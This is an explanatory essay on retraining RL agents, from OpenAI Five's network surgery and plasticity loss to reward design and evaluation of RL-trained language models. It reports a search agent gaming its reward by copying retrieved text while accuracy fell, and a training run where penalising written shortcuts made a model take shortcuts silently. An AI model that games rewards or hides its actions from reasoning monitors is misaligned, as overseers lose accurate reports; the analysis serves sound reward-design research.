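A new input is the simplest case. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2 × (own health) − 1 × (enemy health), which gives 1.1 when the two values are 0.8 and 0.5. The developers add a third input, the time until new creatures appear, and give it a weight of 0. The unit still outputs 1.1 whatever the time is, so the policy behaves exactly as before. In training, the weight moves away from 0 if the new information is useful. In general, the conversion has to satisfy

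π̂(Ê(s)) = π(E(s)) for every game state s

where E and Ê turn the game state into the old and new inputs, and π and π̂ are the old and new policies.

When the team added units inside the network, it gave them random incoming weights, so that they differed from one another, and outgoing weights of 0, so that they did not affect later layers at first. This was impossible for the memory layer, because its outputs feed back into itself. There the team used small random weights, as large as it could make them without a visible loss of skill.

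The optimiser, which calculates the updates, keeps running averages of past gradients. After a restart, these no longer fitted the new network and could disrupt training, so the team set the learning rate to 0 for the first few hours while the averages adjusted. The team also had to convert every stored older version of the agent, because a fifth of the training games used them as opponents.

New actions and rules change the game itself, so no conversion can keep the agent's behaviour identical. For some game updates, the old policy played well enough to adapt after a direct switch to the new version. Where possible, though, the team phased the change in, slowly raising the share of training games that used it from 0% to 100%. If the agent's skill rating fell, the team went back and raised the share more slowly.

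The OpenAI Five team learned to introduce changes gradually after a failure with buyback, an action that returns a dead hero to the game for gold. A script had controlled buyback until the team gave control to the policy in every game at once. The policy used it badly, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. Relearning the old strategy could have taken a great deal of computing.

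Surgery could not easily remove anything, so obsolete inputs stayed in the network as constants. One leftover was a set of 128 numbers from an abandoned experiment with team spirit. Someone later found that setting them all to 0 made the agent win about 55% of games against its unaltered self. Training had probably missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same, a small but clear case of the win rate rising without the reward.

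Newer designs avoid some of this work. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained SpireZero, an agent for the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. Its network accepts any number of items and looks up each one's name in a shared table, so a new card requires no change to the network. They also used distillation, which trains a fresh network to copy an old one's behaviour, so it leaves any damaged or obsolete parts behind.

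### Rerun, the agent trained afresh

After the championship match, the team trained a new agent, Rerun, using the final game version, network and inputs throughout training. The compute figures below are in petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second).

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training period | June 2018 to April 2019 | May to July 2019 |
| Compute for updating the network | 770 by the championship match, 820 in total | 150 |
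| Hyperparameter changes | Many, partly by trial and error | Four settings, on a simplified schedule |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |

Rerun was still improving when the team stopped training it. It was a new agent trained with the same reward as OpenAI Five, and it did better on that reward, unlike the simulated runners that did worse on rewards learned from preferences.

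Berner and colleagues argue that surgery saved time. Twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of ten, although they concede that they would have made fewer changes if they had restarted each time. Surgery also let them move to a new game version eight days before the championship match, when it was too late to restart. Continued training also improved the agent. According to OpenAI, the final version won 99.9% of games against the version that had played in the August tournament.

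However, the continued run used about 5.5 times as much compute as Rerun (820 / 150). A team that saved up its changes and restarted four times would have used less compute, if every restart had been as efficient as Rerun. But Rerun was efficient because the developers already knew which inputs, network size and settings worked. They had learned much of this from OpenAI Five, so nobody could have started Rerun in mid-2018. This comparison suggests that surgery is better while a system is still under development, and that a clean run is better once its design has settled.

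The reason the older agent ended up weaker is less clear, because there was only one run of each kind and the two runs differed in several ways. OpenAI Five had trained on the last major game version for only 17 days, while Rerun had trained on no other version. OpenAI Five also retained effects of past surgeries and of failed experiments with its settings.

Training from scratch caused a problem with the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. OpenAI Five had learned to handle it, but in the final setup, agents that could buy it from the start of training got worse. When the team banned the item, the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the order of changes mattered, because OpenAI Five first encountered the Rapier after team spirit had reached 1. When heroes share less of their reward, an item that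 changes hands may make each hero's reward too erratic to predict. If so, training from scratch needs a schedule for introducing parts of the game as well as one for the hyperparameters.

### Loss of plasticity

Another possible reason is loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things after long training. It differs from forgetting, in which the network loses old skills. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) tested for it with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five. The agents collected jewels in small mazes, with 100 new mazes each round. Agents that kept their weights did worse in later rounds and fell behind agents whose weights were reset every round. This happened even though the same generator produced the mazes for every round.

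Resetting only the last layer did not help. Keeping the weights small or close to their starting values worked better, as did periodically shrinking all the weights and adding a little noise. Poor learning was associated with large weights and with units that had stopped responding, but the study could not establish that these caused it.

SpireZero provides more recent evidence, from real game updates. One update changed 57 cards, 69 other items and 35 monsters. The win rate of the agent for one character, the Ironclad, fell by 10 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues traced almost all of the loss to a single card by reversing the changes one at a time. Further training recovered the loss in three to five hours, with about 3% of the experience used to train the agent from scratch. The agent still played the old version as well as before. The next update changed 40 cards for another character,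 the Fool, and that agent's win rate fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, it had regained only 10 of the 34 points, no faster than it had first learned the character.

Age was apparently not the cause, since a network that had already trained on 3.5 billion decisions adapted to the first game update as quickly as a fresh network distilled from it. Wang and colleagues credit their small training updates, which change the policy about a twentieth as much as usual. When they trained a skilled agent with typical PPO updates instead, its win rate dropped from 73% to between 5% and 11%. They suggest that large, noisy updates may also explain why Rerun overtook OpenAI Five. This is plausible but untested. However, OpenAI Five averaged each update over at least seven times as many time steps as SpireZero did, which should have reduced the noise.

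In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) connect plasticity loss in robot policies to the random variation in a policy's actions, σ, which usually shrinks as PPO training goes on. They show that, under certain conditions, the curvature of the training objective grows in proportion to 1/σ² as σ shrinks. If σ falls to a tenth, a safe learning rate is about 100 times lower, so a rate that worked early in training can ruin the policy later. But as a network's weights grow, the same learning rate has less effect, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) finds that raising it again can restore learning.

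Phasing in a change may help a network keep its plasticity, or ability to learn new things, a benefit the Dota team did not know about. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) replaced sudden switches between tasks with gradual mixtures of the old and new data, and networks lost much less plasticity. Their tests used image labelling and text, not reinforcement learning.

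Larger networks delay the problem. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on eight languages in turn and regularly tested how fast copies of them could learn Vietnamese. All the models eventually learned more slowly. Across sizes from 5 million to 314 million parameters, a model ten times larger lasted about seven times longer before the decline began.

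A good score does not show that a network can still learn. In *Learning, Fast and Slow*, Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) took a language model trained on maths with reinforcement learning and then trained it to check facts. Its accuracy fell to about 0% within 40 steps and stayed there, while the model without the maths training learned the task. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), two ways of preparing a model gave similar scores, but one of the resulting models then improved much more than the other under reinforcement learning. The only reliable test is to train a copy of the network briefly on something new.

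It may also be better to carry over only part of an agent. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) compared pretrained and new networks for estimating returns on six tasks, starting from the same trained policy in both cases. The pretrained network helped little or not at all, and on several tasks it slowed learning.

### When to continue and when to restart

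*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats retraining as a trade-off between its cost, the cost of mistakes and the model's expected performance. After a change, leaving the policy alone often costs least. Suppose further training costs 3 units and revalidation, the tests a policy must pass before use, costs 10. If the change makes the old policy's mistakes cost 1 more unit per week, and the next change is four weeks away, doing nothing costs 4 units and updating costs 13. If the mistakes cost 5 more units per week, doing nothing costs 20, so an update that quickly removes the loss is worthwhile. The game update that hurt the Fool's results changed those of SpireZero's five other characters by less than one point on average, too little to justify retraining them.

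Revalidation can be the largest part of this work because it must be repeated after every update, however short the training. The Dota team's computers took about two hours to play the 750 games used to rate each tested version, but a robot or a medical system may need weeks of supervised trials.

If the policy does need training, continuing is usually cheaper for any single change, but the disadvantages of an old network can build up. Suppose a restart costs 100 more than continuing, and each month since the last restart makes the old policy's mistakes cost 2 more per month than a fresh policy's would. Restarting every k months then adds an average monthly cost of

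100/k + (k − 1)

| Months between restarts | Share of the restart cost | Average cost of ageing | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 | 5 | 19 | 24 |

The best interval here is ten months. SpireZero's small updates suggest that ageing can be harmless, in which case the team would never need to restart because of it. The rate of ageing is hard to know without training a fresh agent for comparison, as the team did with Rerun. A broad change like the Fool's update also weakens the case for continuing, because the old weights save little training.

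Retraining from scratch can be too slow even when a team can afford it. Rerun took two months to train and Dota 2 changed about every two weeks, so a new agent would have been about four updates behind by the time it was ready. A team in that position has to keep the old agent running while the new one trains, then bring the new one up to date with surgery or further training. The compute figures also understate the total cost. Updating the network accounted for only about 30% of OpenAI Five's costs, and most of the rest went to playing the training games.

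Developers who continue training an agent from old weights also need to test it on options it has stopped using. After the first update weakened the Ironclad's card, SpireZero's preference for it halved within about 35 million decisions and soon reached zero. Wang and colleagues then restored the card's original rule and offered the card 156 times, but the agent never took it. With further training, its preference for the card took 400 to 500 million decisions to recover to about half its former level. An agent may likewise keep avoiding a faulty tool after a company repairs it, unless some of the training forces the agent to try the tool.

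## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike OpenAI Five, which began with random play, a large language model has already learned from a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning therefore often changes how frequently the model does things it can already do. The result depends heavily on the starting model, as well as on the reward and the settings.

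### From sampled answers to an update

For a language model, the state is the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The training program samples several answers to each question, scores them, and makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. The score comes either from a reward model trained on people's preferences or from a checker, such as a program that compares the final answer with the correct one. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that this kind of checker gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation.

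A common algorithm is GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

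Teams often add weighted reward terms for format, length or tool use, but GRPO can cancel the weights because it subtracts the mean reward for a question and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a model gives 16 wrong answers to a question, and four of them earn a format bonus of 0.02. The mean reward is 0.005 and the standard deviation is about 0.0087, so those four answers each have an advantage of about 1.73. They would have the same advantage if they had each earned a reward of 1 for being correct and the other 12 had earned 0. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division.

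Many teams also penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model:

objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently two models spread their probability over possible answers. Suppose the starting model gives a correct answer 20% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The best policy under this objective is correct about 40% of the time with β = 1 and over 99.9% of the time with β = 0.1. Like the entropy weight for the walking robots, β has to suit the reward scale.

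### A search agent with high reward and falling accuracy

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a model with four billion parameters that learned to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. When he rewarded only correctness, the agent often answered from memory. He therefore added terms for good searching:

reward = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × repetition − w₄ × invalid actions

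F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the correct answer. Grounding measures how much of the answer appears in the passages the agent found. The other terms penalise the number of searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands.

After 500 training steps, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions correctly. After 1,000 steps, its training reward was about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was about 88%, and the agent made about one search per question. Training collapsed around step 1,302, when the answers became too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit was not the cause.

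The figures at step 1,000 suggest that the agent searched once and answered using the wording of whatever it found. An example with invented numbers shows why this could increase its reward. The example ignores the last two penalties and counts each answer as either right or wrong.

| Strategy | Correct answers | Grounding | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search thoroughly | 40% | 0.6 | 4 |
| Search once and copy | 30% | 0.9 | 1 |
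| Answer from memory | 28% | 0 | 0 |

The average reward for each strategy depends on the weights:

| Weight of grounding | Penalty per search | Search thoroughly | Search once and copy | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.27 | **0.28** |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | **0.42** | 0.38 | 0.28 |

With the first weights, copying earns the highest reward. If a designer notices the copying and cuts the grounding weight, the agent stops searching altogether. Verma argues that new weights only replace one exploit with another, because the agent can always earn the extra terms without being correct. He bases this on the structure of the formula, not on a run with different weights. The last row shows that he overstates it, since thorough searching earns the highest reward when the weights are small enough. How small they must be depends on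 how accurate each strategy is, which can change during training or with another starting model.

### Extra reward only for correct answers

Verma's solution makes the extra terms depend on correctness:

reward = F1 + gate × (all other terms), where gate = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1))

The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. With the first pair of weights in the example, thorough searching now earns 0.43, copying 0.39 and answering from memory 0.28. With the second pair, they earn 0.34, 0.29 and 0.28 respectively. Thorough searching earns the most with both pairs, so the designer has much more freedom in choosing the weights.

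An agent can still exploit the reward to some extent. If the grounding weight were 3, copying would earn 0.88 and thorough searching 0.87. The gate also applies to the penalties, so an agent that makes 20 useless searches and gets the answer wrong isn't penalized for the searches. And if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate removes the extra terms so often that they provide almost no training signal. Verma recommends starting such tasks with supervised training, partial credit or easier questions.

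In Verma's runs, the gate stopped the reward hacking. The agent trained on F1 alone collapsed after making more and more needless searches. An agent trained without the gate kept learning for longer than that, but did worse than the gated version. Verma reports no error bars for these comparisons and had not finished testing the effect of removing individual terms. His best checkpoints averaged 28.2% on six benchmarks, compared with 33.9% for a published agent with three billion parameters. If the earlier 26.8% covers the same benchmarks, the gate mainly prevented the later decline and raised the peak only slightly.

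Limiting the size of the extra terms can also make a plain sum safer. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds two terms to get the reward for each step of an agent's attempt. The first is +1 or −1 for the final outcome, and the second is the average of three verdicts on that step from a reward model, each also +1 or −1. A step in a failed attempt therefore receives at most 0, and a step in a successful one receives at least 0. If the verdicts counted double, a step judged good in a failed attempt could receive 1, and a step judged bad in a successful one could receive −1.

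### A penalty on the wrong text

A reward term with a sensible purpose and weight can still do harm if the program applies it to the wrong part of the output. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

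To illustrate the incentive with invented numbers, suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes the checker, and the penalty is 0.5.

| Behaviour | Penalty for taking the shortcut | Penalty for writing about it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | **0.6** | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, discussed openly | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.5 | **1** |

A larger penalty would not help in the right-hand column, because a silent shortcut would still earn 1. The team has to change what the penalty measures. It also has to detect silent shortcuts some other way, such as by inspecting the model's actions, because the left-hand column applies only if the program catches them.

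The mistake is hard to notice from the reasoning alone, because a count of the shortcuts the model discussed would have shown a large improvement. Google gives the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Random rewards that helped one model family

In Hungry Thirsty, the same reward produced very different results with different algorithms, and changing the starting model can have a similar effect when training language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with five different rewards. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4% before this training.

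| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on eight other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers. OLMo models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers, and Llama models gained little from the faulty rewards or got worse.

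The starting model is therefore also part of the learning context. A team that tests a new reward only on Qwen2.5-Math might see a gain of 20 points and credit the reward, even though random rewards would have produced as large a gain. Shao and colleagues retested two published training methods and found the same pattern, with strong gains on Qwen models and often none on others.

Part of the explanation is a habit that Qwen2.5-Math had before this training. It often wrote Python code while solving a problem, although it had no way to run the code and had to predict the output itself. The habit helped this model and hurt others:

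| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

Training on random rewards raised the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code to 95.6%. If the two accuracies in the table had stayed the same, this change alone would have produced about half of the observed gain, raising the model's score to about 59.5%.

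Shao and colleagues also tested the habit of using Python directly. When they made each answer begin with a sentence about using Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 64.4% without training, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they combined the format reward with a ban on Python, Qwen2.5-Math-7B no longer improved, while OLMo2-7B-SFT, which had got worse with the format reward alone, gained 8.9 points. But when they added the ban to the reward for wrong answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained as much on MATH-500 as it had without the ban, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

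### Why a random reward might teach anything

Random rewards favour no answer on average, yet training on them can strengthen a particular habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. With a typical limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before the limit applies, but from 0.01 to only 0.012. Clipping could therefore favour what the model already does often. In their tests, runs without clipping did not reliably improve, and the results varied greatly with the random seed.

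Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but then training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much.

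Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models benefit most because random rewards do them less damage. If n of G sampled answers are correct, the expected damage is

n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. But it measures how much useful signal is lost when random rewards replace correct ones. On average, random rewards do not push the model towards correct answers at any level of accuracy. The argument may explain why strong models are more stable under random rewards, but it does not explain why they improve.

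Memorised test questions are another possible cause. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5 had already seen MATH-500 problems, and that training on random rewards helped it recall the answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME, an American mathematics competition, fit this account. Random and wrong-answer rewards each raised scores by 10.2 points on the 2024 questions. On the 2025 questions, which were written after the models' training data was collected, the faulty rewards changed scores by only −0.4 to 4.5 points.

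Chen and colleagues' Llama result is weak evidence against memorisation. They cite it because it shows that the effect was not confined to Qwen, but they also report that the model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 material. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of answers to particular layers of the network. However, it treats a question as leaked if the model gets it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also happen if the model switched to a better way of solving problems.

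The gains may also look large because the starting scores were measured too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported score before training was well below the official or independently measured score for the same model. Some models did worse after reinforcement learning than a properly tested model did without it.

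An independent test of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a starting score of 64.3% on MATH-500, not 49.4%. From that baseline, random rewards would have added about 6.5 points, correct rewards 14.2, and the format reward nothing. This comparison is rough because the trained models might also have scored higher under the independent test's settings. But changes to the prompt alone have produced gains of similar size. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that adding meaningless placeholder text raised the score by 19.4%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a single worked example in the prompt raised it from 51.0% to 75.4%.

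Some of the improvement may come from the model finishing more of its answers. The same study found that up to about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers ended in repetition, which can prevent the model from giving a result. Code, recall and fewer unfinished answers could all contribute, and a correct reward would also strengthen all three. A fair test of a new reward therefore needs a properly prompted starting model, a random reward for comparison, recent questions and at least one model from another family.

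### Test settings that matter as much as training

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed used to sample answers. On small benchmarks, the standard deviation of scores between runs was 5 to 15 percentage points. The 2024 AIME set has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

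Changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampled answers are, also moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing the hardware moved them by up to 8. Shortening the limit on answer length or leaving out the prompt format a model was trained with lowered scores.

Differences between runs are large enough to be mistaken for improvement. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model averaged 28.7% on the 2024 AIME questions, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Two runs of this model would differ by more than about 6.8 points roughly a third of the time. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten.

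They then checked published claims of improvement from reinforcement learning, using the same test procedure for all models. The indented rows show models trained from the model above them.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| – Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| – DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
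| – LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| – Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |

The strong gains reported for Open-RS1 disappeared in the retest. DeepScaleR's gains remained in both years, so a sound training procedure can produce gains that persist under stricter testing. LIMR and Oat-Zero clearly improved on MATH-500 and the 2024 competition, but not on the 2025 one. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older benchmarks. With 30 questions a year, the difference could partly reflect which questions came up, but the same pattern appeared in several models.

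The experiments varied the seeds used for testing but not those used for training. Repeating the training with different seeds would probably add more variation, as it did with the walking robots. The models were also small, so the results do not show how much reinforcement learning improves larger models.

### Agents with changed tools and limits

An agent that uses tools also depends on the software around it, which describes the tools, passes on its commands and determines when the agent stops. Verma's search agent did badly on questions that required several searches because it ran out of turns. Raising the limit to four turns improved accuracy on these questions by about 15 percentage points. Verma concludes that the agent already had the ability to answer them. This is plausible, but training continued after the change, so some of the gain may come from learning to use the extra turns.

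Verma also rewrote the description of the search tool. Scores on held-out questions rose strongly over the next 650 training steps, although the training reward barely changed. When he changed the wording without further training, the best version improved accuracy by about one point on average. The new description may therefore have helped mainly by changing what the agent learned.

Two later tests of Verma's best agent gave average accuracies of about 30.8% and 23.1%, although both used 500 questions per dataset. Verma has not determined the cause, but lists the tool description, the answer-extraction program, the saved version of the model and the state of the search system among the possibilities. The unexplained difference of 7.7 points is larger than the drop from 26.8% to 19.9% that revealed the reward hacking. A fall in accuracy is therefore good evidence against a reward only if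 the test setup stayed the same.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether training carries over to new tasks, rather than new tools. They trained an agent to operate a computer by looking at the screen, leaving out tasks that involved the Chrome browser or several applications. Its success rate rose from 40.4% to 52.1% on the kinds of task it trained on and from 16.1% to 21.3% on the excluded kinds. Both are relative gains of roughly 30%, so the training carried over. The agent was already much worse at the excluded tasks before training, so its low score on them is not a sign of overfitting.

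The agent still used the same kind of screen and the same kinds of action. To test whether it depends on that interface, a team could keep the model fixed and rename the commands, reorder their arguments or change how results are displayed, while keeping the tasks equally hard. This is like recolouring the cars in Freeway. If the score fell, the team could restore one detail at a time to find the cause, and try a clearer tool description before training the model further.
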